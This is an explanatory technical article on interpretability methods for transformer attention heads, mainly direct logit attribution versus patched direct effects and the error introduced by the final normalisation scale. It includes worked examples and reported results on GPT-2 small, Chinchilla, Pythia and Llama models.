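# Direct effects and assigned functions of attention heads, and why they can diverge

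## What does an attention head do, and in what sense does it have a function?

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. A typical layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

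Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, usually name a head for the tokens it attends to. If a head attends from the end of a sentence to a person's name, they may describe it as a head that copies names. The head's direct effect on the prediction is how much its own output raises or lowers the next token's score while everything after the head stays the same. This effect often matches the function researchers assign to the head, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

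### The residual stream

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Every head and every MLP reads the vector at a position and adds its own output vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it by adding its negative.

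Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as a single block, in which the model joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one slice per head and got the same result by adding one vector per head, so it makes sense to ask what a single head writes to the residual stream. Each head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore write to parts of the stream that do not overlap and never interact.

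The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. A head in the tenth layer computes its output from a stream that already contains the output of the first nine layers, so changing an early head also changes many later terms.

Some recent models, such as those described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), replace the single stream and its plain addition with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which use several parallel streams (four in Motif 3) and learned weights that mix them at each layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type and point out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. If the mixing weights are fixed at their values for a given prompt, as in their ablation experiments, the final state is still a sum of writes, but the mixing in every later layer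 reweights each write. The classic work on attention heads studied only models with one stream.

### One head in two steps

A head first computes how much to take from each position. One learned matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and another turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. Saying that a head "looks at" or "attends to" a token means only that the weight there is large. The query and key matrices always act together as a product, which researchers call the QK circuit.

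The head then turns what it reads into what it writes. Two further matrices, value and output, also act as one product, the OV circuit. It converts the vector at each position into a contribution, and the head adds the weighted sum of these contributions to the stream at the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

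```
weight on position j:          a_ij = softmax over j of ( x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d_h )
output written at position i:  h_i  = Σ_j  a_ij · x_j · W_OV
```

Here x_i is the stream at position i (a row vector) and d_h is the width of the head. Because W_QK appears only in the upper line and W_OV only in the lower one, training can produce almost any combination of the two. We therefore can't infer what a head does with the information it reads from the choice of source position alone.

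Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this separation in very small models with a single layer of heads. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at". The OV circuit then acts only on the vector for "keep", without information about which of the two words is the current one. So the head makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word, which also promotes the wrong phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Such errors were common in the heads they examined.

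### From the stream to a prediction

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has a direction in the unembedding, and its logit measures how far the stream extends in that direction. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little on its own, and researchers often report the difference between two.

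Before the unembedding, a normalisation step rescales the stream to keep its overall size under control. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so every component influences it a little. If the divisor is held fixed, the logits are a sum with one term per component. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes the output of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, in this form. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, which gives 5,200 terms. A head's term in this sum is the usual estimate of its direct effect.

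### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about heads and their effects comes from one small task, which is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this indirect object identification and study it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

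The right name received an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. The logit difference leaves out most of that half because it compares only "Mary" and "John". It separates the choice between the two names from whether a name should come next at all, and a head can contribute to one without contributing to the other.

A simple procedure solves the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out most of a procedure like this, including "name mover heads", which attend from the last position to earlier names and copy those names. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies the same task in small transformers without MLPs, where the residual stream before the unembedding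 contains only embeddings and the outputs of heads.

### Ablation, and three kinds of effect

To learn whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output and measuring how the model's prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name was present but not which name it was. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a single other input. Lieberum and colleagues, who studied multiple-choice questions, took that output from a question with a different correct answer.

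The choice of replacement affects the result. A head whose output is the same in every reference sentence will look useless under mean ablation, even if the model depends on it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros or random noise can instead exaggerate a head's importance, because they can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and some of the damage then comes from the intervention itself.

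Ablation also mixes different routes of influence. Lieberum and colleagues explain this with a diagram of three nodes, in which A affects B both directly and through C. For example, A could be an attention head, C a later component that reads from the residual stream, and B the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

- The **total effect** of A is the change in B when someone alters A and lets everything after it recompute.
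- The **direct effect** is the change in B when the alteration travels only along the arrow from A to B, while C keeps the output it had before.
- The **indirect effect** is the part that travels through C.

Suppose A's own write adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and C responds to that write by contributing 0.7 less than it otherwise would. A then has a direct effect of 1.0, an indirect effect of −0.7 and a total effect of 0.3. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total if the final normalisation is held fixed, because the logits are then a plain sum of writes. If the normalisation is free to change, they add up only approximately.

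The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, and their meaning has since shifted. Judea Pearl's standard example is a drug with a side effect for which patients take aspirin. The drug acts on the illness directly, and also indirectly through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the idea to language models. In that study, the drug corresponds to an edit to the text, such as changing "she" to "he", and the aspirin corresponds to an attention head. The indirect effect is whatever the edit does through the head, and the direct effect is everything that bypasses it. Later work treats the head itself as the cause, so the 2020 paper's indirect effect through a head corresponds most closely to the head's total effect in the newer usage.

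Even the newer usage of "direct effect" varies. Wang and colleagues count a route as direct even if it passes through MLPs, as long as it avoids other attention heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count only what the head's own output adds directly to the next-token prediction. The one-term-per-component sum gives this narrower quantity, and most of the recent figures for "direct effects" refer to it.

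### Who gives a head its function?

Developers train a language model by adjusting all its weights together so that it gives a higher probability to the text in its training data. The objective has no term for individual heads, so training doesn't assign any head a function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as "grown" rather than built.

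A head has the weights it has because weights like those lowered the prediction error, so training arguably gives it a purpose, much as natural selection does for the heart. But the training signal reaches those weights along every route from the head to the output, both directly and through later components, and it is averaged over all the training text. Any such purpose would therefore concern the head's total effect across that text, which may not match what the head appears to do on sentences about Mary and John.

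In practice, researchers assign the function. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affected the output, then examined their attention patterns, and then ran experiments suited to each head's "hypothesized function". This order is sensible, but the name remains a hypothesis supported by one task. The phrase "intended functionality" implies more than that, because a function is literally intended only where people set a head's weights by hand or trained the head towards a chosen attention pattern.

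Some attention heads may have no function that can be described briefly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that heads, like neurons, often "fail to map cleanly onto functionally meaningful roles". Even a good description leaves things out. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) borrows the term "mechanism sketch" from philosophy for a functional account that deliberately omits structural detail, and the term fits most names for heads. For example, the short label "copies the indirect object to the output" combines claims about different parts of the network.

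One claim is that, at the final "to", the head attends mostly to "Mary". The QK circuit determines this, given what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Another claim is that the vector the head adds directly raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", which depends on the OV circuit and the unembedding. The label also implies something about what later components do with that vector. An MLP may amplify or cancel it. A later head may read it into its query or keys, which changes where that head attends, or into its values, which changes what that head carries forward.

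Different weights determine where a head attends, what it writes and how later components respond, so one of these can't be inferred from another. A head could attend almost entirely to "Mary" and write a vector that favours neither name. It could favour "Mary" strongly while a later component offsets the gain. It could also have no direct effect on either name and still determine where a later head attends.

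## How is a head's direct effect on the prediction calculated?

The usual way to estimate a head's direct effect is direct logit attribution (DLA). It takes the vector that the head added to the residual stream and measures how far that vector points towards a given next token. One ordinary run of the model is enough to calculate this for every head and MLP.

### Splitting a logit into terms

The calculation starts from r, the final residual stream vector at the position where the model predicts the next token. This vector is the sum of the token's embedding and all the outputs later added to the stream, so r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ, with one C for each component.

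Before the unembedding, the model normalises r. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both rescale r and multiply each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. Subtracting a mean and multiplying by fixed gains are linear operations, so researchers can merge them into the unembedding matrix, as Lieberum and colleagues did with Chinchilla's gains. This leaves a division by a single number, the scale S. As an approximation, DLA freezes S at its value in the ordinary run.

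With S frozen, the logit of a token t splits into one term per component:

```
logit(t) = (r · w_t) / S + b_t
         = (C₁ · w_t) / S + (C₂ · w_t) / S + … + (Cₙ · w_t) / S + b_t
```

Here w_t is the token's direction in the merged unembedding, and b_t is a constant that doesn't depend on the text. The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. Rushing and Nanda define the direct effect of a component as its term in this sum, where t is the correct next token.

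A difference between two logits splits in the same way. For the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, the direction is u = w_Mary − w_John, and each component contributes (C · u) / S.

The split is exact for the run that produced it, but it doesn't predict what the model would do on a different input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note from Columbia University, explains that updates to the stream are additive, which is a weaker property than linearity. Doubling the vector that a head reads would not necessarily double its output, because the head's attention pattern could change too.

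### Splitting a head's term by source position

A head's output is itself a sum, with one part for each position it reads from. Let a_j be the attention weight on position j, and let o_j be the value vector at that position after multiplication by the output matrix. This is the vector the head would write if it put all its attention on j. The head's term then splits again:

```
contribution of position j = a_j × (o_j · u) / S
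```

The first factor comes from the QK circuit and is never negative. The second comes from the OV circuit and the unembedding, and it can be positive, negative, or zero.

In a toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream, let u = (1, −1, 0) stand for "Mary" minus "John", and let S = 2. A head puts 0.8 of its attention on position A and 0.2 on position B.

```
position A:  o_A = (0.1, 0.1, 2.0)     0.8 × (0.1 − 0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0
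position B:  o_B = (1.5, −0.5, 0)      0.2 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.2
```

The head's direct effect on the logit difference is 0.2, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by about 1.22. All of this effect comes from position B. Position A receives four times as much attention and adds a vector about five times as long to the head's output, but it contributes nothing to the direct effect. The first two entries of A's vector cancel in the subtraction, and the third lies in a dimension where u is zero. A later head or MLP could still use that third entry, but DLA does not measure such indirect effects.

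The formula credits a position with everything a head reads there. When a late head reads the position of "Mary", this includes information that earlier layers have added from other tokens. The formula also takes the attention weights as given. If the second "John" in a sentence causes the head to attend to "Mary", the formula still credits the resulting write entirely to the position of "Mary".

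### Which tokens to compare

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so researchers measure a token's logit relative to a baseline. The choice of baseline can change which heads and positions look important.

The toy example can show this with a few more invented details. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Mary", "John" and "the", with unembedding directions (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The difference between the first two is still (1, −1, 0). The same head now gets these scores:

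| What is measured | Position A | Position B | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of "Mary" | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| "Mary" minus the average of all three tokens | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| "Mary" minus the average of the two names | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Position A raises both names equally, which helps the model predict a name instead of "the". This effect counts in the first two rows but not in the last two. So A has a larger effect than B on one reasonable measure and no effect on another.

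Rushing and Nanda use the measure in the second row, which centres the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary. This removes any constant shift and requires no choice of a rival token, so it suits ordinary text, where there is often no obvious wrong answer to compare with. However, the average gives every token the same weight, and nearly all of GPT-2's about 50,000 tokens are implausible at any given point. A head that lowers the logits of thousands of tokens that already had negligible probability gets a high centred score for the correct token while barely changing its probability. A head that raises the correct token's logit directly can get the same score.

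A difference between two tokens avoids this problem because the other tokens drop out. However, it hides anything that raises both tokens equally, such as position A's contribution, and it can pick up preferences unrelated to the task. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. The logit difference between the animals reflects the model's information about their sizes, but also which animal's name is more common in text. They suggest adding matching prompts about which animal is smaller. The preference for the common name then helps on one version and hurts on the other, so it cancels on average.

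For tasks with a fixed list of answers, a third option is to subtract the average logit of the listed answers from the logit of the correct one. Lieberum and colleagues scored components this way on multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. The resulting score is three quarters of the gap between the correct letter and the average of the three wrong ones. It misses any component that raises all four letters equally, an effect the model needs in order to answer with a letter at all. They accepted this because they wanted to know how the model picks the right letter, and they noted that a full investigation would need the whole-vocabulary average as well. The score also doesn't distinguish among the wrong letters, so a head that only separates the correct letter from one wrong letter can get the same score as a head that separates it moderately from all three.

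### The causal definition

DLA is calculated from one run of the model, but a direct effect is causal, meaning it concerns what would happen if something were different. The standard definitions come from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl stresses that many of these concepts need a reference value, a baseline for measuring the change.

Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and Z the mediator, a variable that X influences and that influences Y in turn. Write x* for the reference value of X, x for the altered value, and Z(x) for the value Z takes when X is x. A later paper with the same main title, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), states the definitions as differences between averages. For a single case they are:

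```
total effect            =  Y(x,  Z(x))   −  Y(x*, Z(x*))
natural direct effect   =  Y(x,  Z(x*))  −  Y(x*, Z(x*))
natural indirect effect =  Y(x*, Z(x))   −  Y(x*, Z(x*))
```

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when X changes but Z keeps the value it would have had without that change. It differs from the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets Z to the same chosen value for both values of X. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but they can compute both outcomes for a language model on the same sentence. They can also combine the two runs by storing a component's value in one and inserting it in the other.

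Vig and colleagues used this method. In one of their examples, X is a word in the prompt "The nurse said that", and Y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she", so the edit raised that difference by about 4.5. To find the natural direct effect relative to some component, they made the same edit but held that component at its value for "nurse".

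For a head's own direct effect, X is the head's output and Z is everything computed after it. If Z includes S, S stays fixed too.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure effects along chosen routes. Ordinary activation patching, which includes resample ablation, measures a total effect. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out, this can't distinguish a chain in which A affects C only through B from a structure in which A also affects C directly. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it sends the changed output only to a chosen target.

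To find the heads in GPT-2 small that directly affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", Wang and colleagues repeated this procedure for each head at the last position:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated random names, and store the output of the head under study.
3. Run the original sentence again with that head's output replaced by the one from step 2. Hold all other heads at their outputs from step 1, and let the MLPs and normalisation layers recompute.
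4. Compute the logits from the resulting final residual stream, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

They averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. They later called these three heads name movers.

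Because the MLPs recompute in step 3, the result includes their response to the changed head, which DLA leaves out. In GPT-2, an MLP follows the heads in every layer, so even a head in the final layer has one MLP after it. Suppose that replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 0.15 through the head's own write, and that a later MLP's response lowers it by another 0.05. The procedure of Wang and colleagues gives a direct effect of −0.20, while a method that also froze the MLPs would give −0.15.

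Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any set of routes through a network, and their notation makes the difference easy to see. They consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

```
f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x
```

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label turns the routes into separate inputs:

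```
f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀
```

Let f₀ be an attention head and f₁ a later MLP. To measure the head's direct effect in the narrow sense, a researcher sets only x₁ to the new input. This changes f₀(x₁) but leaves the input to f₁ the same. The procedure of Wang and colleagues corresponds to changing both x₁ and x₃, so f₁ also responds to the head's new output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that patching a set of paths gives a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

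They also use the method in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues. They start from a claim about which routes matter, patch all the others, and check that the output barely changes. This tests whether the chosen routes are sufficient for the behaviour. It doesn't show that the claim includes every route that matters, because if several heads do the same job, a claim that names only some of them can still pass.

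### What DLA compares a head with

Path patching compares a head's output with its output on another input. DLA involves no second input, so its reference point is less obvious. A derivation by Rushing and Nanda shows how the two fit together. They consider a head with no later components except the final normalisation, and they replace its output with the output from another text. If DE is the head's DLA value before the replacement, DE′ the value after it, and S′ the new scale, the logit changes by

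```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (DE′ − DE)
```

If the scale stays frozen, S′ = S, so the first term is zero and the change is DE′ − DE. The same holds for a head in any layer if the researcher also freezes every later head and MLP, because only the head's own term in the sum changes. The patched direct effect is then the difference between the DLA values of the head's two outputs.

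A single DLA value is the special case in which the other output is the zero vector. It measures how the logit differs from what it would be if the head had written nothing and everything else had stayed the same. A head may never output zero on real text, although zero is a natural reference in the algebra.

The two references give different results when part of a head's output stays the same from one input to the next. The toy head's full output is (0.38, −0.02, 1.6). If it writes (0.2, 0.1, 1.5) when the sentence contains unrelated names, its DLA value for "Mary" minus "John" is then 0.05, and the patched direct effect is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Plain DLA also counts the remaining 0.05, which patching leaves out because it favours "Mary" whichever names appear in the sentence.

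The gap is wider when the logits are centred over the three tokens. The head's DLA value for "Mary" is 0.40 on the original sentence and 0.30 after the replacement, so patching gives a change of only −0.10. On this measure, the head mostly promotes names in general, which it does on both sentences. The DLA value is the right figure for what the head contributes to the logit, and the patching change is the right figure for what it contributes about these particular names.

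The choice matters less when the replacement output comes from unrelated text. When Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output from a random passage, the new DLA value for the original correct token was usually close to zero, because that token had no connection to the passage. The change in direct effect was then roughly −DE, and for convenience they often reported the original DLA value instead of the difference. That shortcut wouldn't be reliable for sentences built from one template, because the two inputs share most of their structure.

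Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how much the reference can matter in a real model. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it completes with another number 88.1% of the time. When they fed head 5.6 an input whose number they had corrupted with random noise, this fell to 82.5%. When they fed it an input with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. They guess that both heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. These interventions changed every route through a head, so they measured total effects, but a direct effect depends on the reference for the same reason.

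DLA's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Lieberum and colleagues used it to score all the components of Chinchilla from one run per prompt, whereas patching requires a new computation for each head. Patching can take nearly as little compute if a researcher wants only the narrow direct effect. The researcher can take the final residual stream, subtract the head's original output, add the replacement and recompute the logits, which also lets S change.

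### Per-position scores on conflicting instructions

Developers of chat models want instructions in the system prompt, which usually come from whoever deploys the model, to override conflicting instructions from the user. Models often follow the user anyway. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used the per-position formula to examine whether this tendency shows up in what attention heads contribute from each instruction.

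Zeng used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, and 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. For each prompt, Zeng took the first token the model predicted and summed the contributions to its logit from all heads in all layers, separately for the token positions of each instruction. When a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.52% of cases. In a comparison set, both instructions came from the user, and the prompt presented one of them as the majority view. The majority instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71.01% of these cases. This fits earlier findings that models follow such social cues more reliably than they follow the system prompt.

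The scores are weaker evidence than the gap between those percentages suggests. They use the raw logit of the predicted token with no comparison token, so a contribution that raises every logit counts as support. The first token of an answer may also fit both instructions, since a reply of ten sentences and a reply of four can begin with the same word. And because the user's message comes after the system prompt, earlier layers can copy information from the system instruction into the message's positions. The formula would credit that information to the user.

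Another problem is that Zeng converts the totals into shares by dividing each by their sum. If the system instruction contributes 1 and the user's contributes −2, the sum is −1, and the shares are −1 and 2. The user's instruction then appears to dominate, although it lowered the token's logit and the system instruction raised it.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to choose which heads to modify. They score each head on the first predicted token and select those in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. In these heads, they scale up the stored value vectors at the system instruction's positions and scale down those at the user instruction's positions. A head's output is linear in its value vectors, so if the attention weights are unchanged, scaling one value vector scales that position's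 contribution by the same factor without changing the contributions of other positions. Changing one attention weight would affect all the others, because the weights must sum to one.

After the edits, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system instruction in 92.0% of responses on one set of conflicts, up from 4.9%. Adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to always follow the constraint raised the share only to 31.7%. The result supports using the per-position formula to choose which heads to edit. It doesn't confirm the individual scores, because the edits changed whole responses through every later component, and Zeng and colleagues left normalisation out of the scores.

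## How accurate is the usual estimate of the direct effect?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) would be exact if the final normalisation scale S stayed at its original value. But S depends on the whole residual stream, so removing a head's output changes it. S divides every component's contribution, so a change of even one or two per cent rescales the entire logit. This can matter because a single head usually supplies only a small part of that logit.

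### What removing a head does to the scale

Let r be the final residual stream, C the head's output and w the direction of the correct token. (The constant b_t plays no part, because it is the same before and after.) Subtracting C from the stream changes the scale from S to S′, and the exact direct effect is the old logit minus the new one:

```
old logit = (r · w) / S
new logit = (r · w − C · w) / S′
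          = (S/S′) × (old logit − DLA)          because DLA = (C · w) / S

exact direct effect = old logit − new logit
                    = (S/S′) × DLA + (1 − S/S′) × old logit
```

Suppose the token's logit is 10, the head's DLA is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, so removing the head lowers the scale by about 2%. The exact direct effect is then 0.5 × 1.02 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.31, so DLA is too high by 0.19. If the scale falls by 5%, the exact effect is zero. If it falls further, the effect is negative, and removing a head that writes towards the correct token raises that token's logit.

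Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the scale S because S is proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of it. They expect the drop to be largest when the head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token.

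The gap between DLA and the exact direct effect may not be an error in DLA. If the final stream is the sum of two identical vectors from two heads, removing either one halves both the stream and S, so the logits stay the same and each head has an exact direct effect of zero. DLA gives each head half of the logit. The exact effect correctly predicts the result of removing one head's write, but DLA better describes how the logit is made up, because its terms add up to the logit and exact effects generally don't.

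The two figures also correspond to different definitions of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat a change in S as part of the model's response to the ablation, so by their definition it causes no error in DLA. Other researchers let S change when they compute the direct effect, so for them DLA is an approximation.

### The size of the gap in GPT-2 small

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far DLA differs from the exact direct effect. They calculated each attention head's effect on the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 small, using both methods. The data were 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They divided the average absolute gap between the two values by the average absolute exact effect.

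| Version of GPT-2 small | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| After fine-tuning that removed the varying scale | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

To make the third version, they replaced the scale in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. The second version, a control, had the same number of extra training steps but kept its normalisation. The intervals for the first two versions overlap heavily, so the results don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning widens the gap. The zero in the last row follows from the algebra, since S′ equals S when the scale is constant.

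The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each head's score is off by about half. Baroni and colleagues chose this measure because the gap was not consistently proportional to the size of the effect. This is probably because DLA minus the exact effect equals (S/S′ − 1) × (logit − DLA), which depends mostly on the token's logit and on how much the head lengthens the stream. A head with a DLA of 0.02 and one with a DLA of 2 could both be off by about 0.1. Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so a modest absolute gap can be a large percentage of the average effect, and the scores of the strongest heads may be off by much less than 49%.

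The percentage also depends on whether the researchers centred the logits. In the earlier example of a head with a DLA of 0.5, the token might have a centred logit of 10 but a raw logit of 40, because the stream raises every token's logit by 30. The head itself adds nothing to that 30. If S/S′ is 1.02, the head's exact effect is 0.31 on the centred logit but 0.51 − 0.80 = −0.29 on the raw one. The difference of 0.60 is the same for all tokens, so it doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

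Baroni and colleagues don't say whether they centred their logits, and their formulas multiply by the unembedding matrix without subtracting an average. If the matrix was already centred, the logits would be too. Otherwise, the 49% could include a shift that doesn't affect the prediction.

Comparing two tokens removes the common shift and often shrinks the remaining gap too. The exact formula still holds with the logit difference in place of the logit. On the indirect object identification sentences, "Mary" beat "John" by 3.56 on average, so a ratio of 1.02 would subtract only about 0.07 from a head's effect, compared with 0.20 for a logit of 10. If the model gives two tokens equal logits, rescaling doesn't change their difference.

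### How the type of ablation affects the scale

Baroni and colleagues subtracted a head's whole output, which amounts to zero-ablating its direct route to the logits. Other replacements tend to disturb the scale less. Rushing and Nanda compared three kinds of ablation on head 11.2 of the small open model Pythia-160M. They ran the model on a million tokens of the Pile and kept the 2% where the head's direct effect was highest. S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

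They chose a head that shows the phenomenon well and tokens on which the phenomenon should be strong, so these shares don't describe heads in general. The pattern across ablations also has exceptions, such as one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small for which all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

Another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shows more cleanly how the scale affects the prediction. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer work in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Any mismatch between the frozen-scale prediction and the actual change in the logit must therefore come from S. Zero-ablating this head shortened the stream by around 5% and sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's DLA was positive. Under the formula, this can happen whenever the second term outweighs the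 first.

Rushing and Nanda also estimated how much the scale offsets the loss of a head across several models. They used resample ablation, again on each head's top 2% of tokens, and divided the part of the logit recovered through normalisation by the head's original direct effect. Small direct effects in the denominator produced extreme ratios, so before averaging they set token values below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers.

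This clipping makes the 30% hard to interpret. For example, if the recovery were 500% of the direct effect on three tokens and −50% on seven others, the average would be 30% with clipping and 115% without it. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their figure could partly reflect recovery exceeding the head's direct effect in 30% of cases, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, the total compensation by later parts of the model, but their calculation divides by the direct effect instead.

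### Does the approximation improve in larger models?

Lieberum and colleagues defend freezing the scale for Chinchilla. They report that patching any one component changed the final scale only slightly, because the last layers together mostly determine it, but they give no figure for the change. They also warn that the approximation may fail when researchers zero-ablate components in those last layers. This matters because heads with large direct effects are often near the end of a model. The two Chinchilla components with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues list the frozen scale as one of several possible reasons.

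A small change in scale can still cause a large percentage error in DLA. Suppose 5,000 components write vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Removing one lowers the scale by 0.01%, which makes its exact effect on a token with a logit of 10 about 0.001 smaller than its DLA. The average DLA is only 10/5,000 = 0.002, so DLA is twice the exact effect for an average component. For a component with a DLA of 0.5, the same difference is negligible. The approximation is therefore most reliable for the few components with unusually large effects in a large model, which are the ones Lieberum and colleagues wanted to find, and much less reliable for adding up or ranking many weak ones.

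Heimersheim (2024) offers a different defence of freezing the scale in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. He removed the varying scales from GPT-2 small and retrained it on about 500 million tokens. Its prediction loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control that kept them. He concluded that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour".

The evidence for that is indirect. Freezing all the scales at once, without gradual retraining, broke the model, so the original weights depended on them. The experiment shows that a similar model can learn to do without them, but it is weaker evidence of how the original uses them. But DLA is a milder approximation than the one Heimersheim tested, because it takes S from each run instead of using one constant for all texts.

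Some components work mainly through the scale. Baroni and colleagues examined "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's final MLP, which write long vectors that change all logits by nearly the same amount. These vectors increase S, which pulls the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. On centred logits, DLA gives such a neuron a score near zero, although it affects the prediction. When they replaced the activations of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. Doing the same in the version without varying scales had no effect. DLA would also miss an attention head that worked this way.

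### Normalising a head's output on its own

DLA divides a head's output by the scale of the full residual stream. Passing only the head's output through the final normalisation layer and then the unembedding can remove the differences in size that DLA should measure, because the layer may calculate a new scale from that output.

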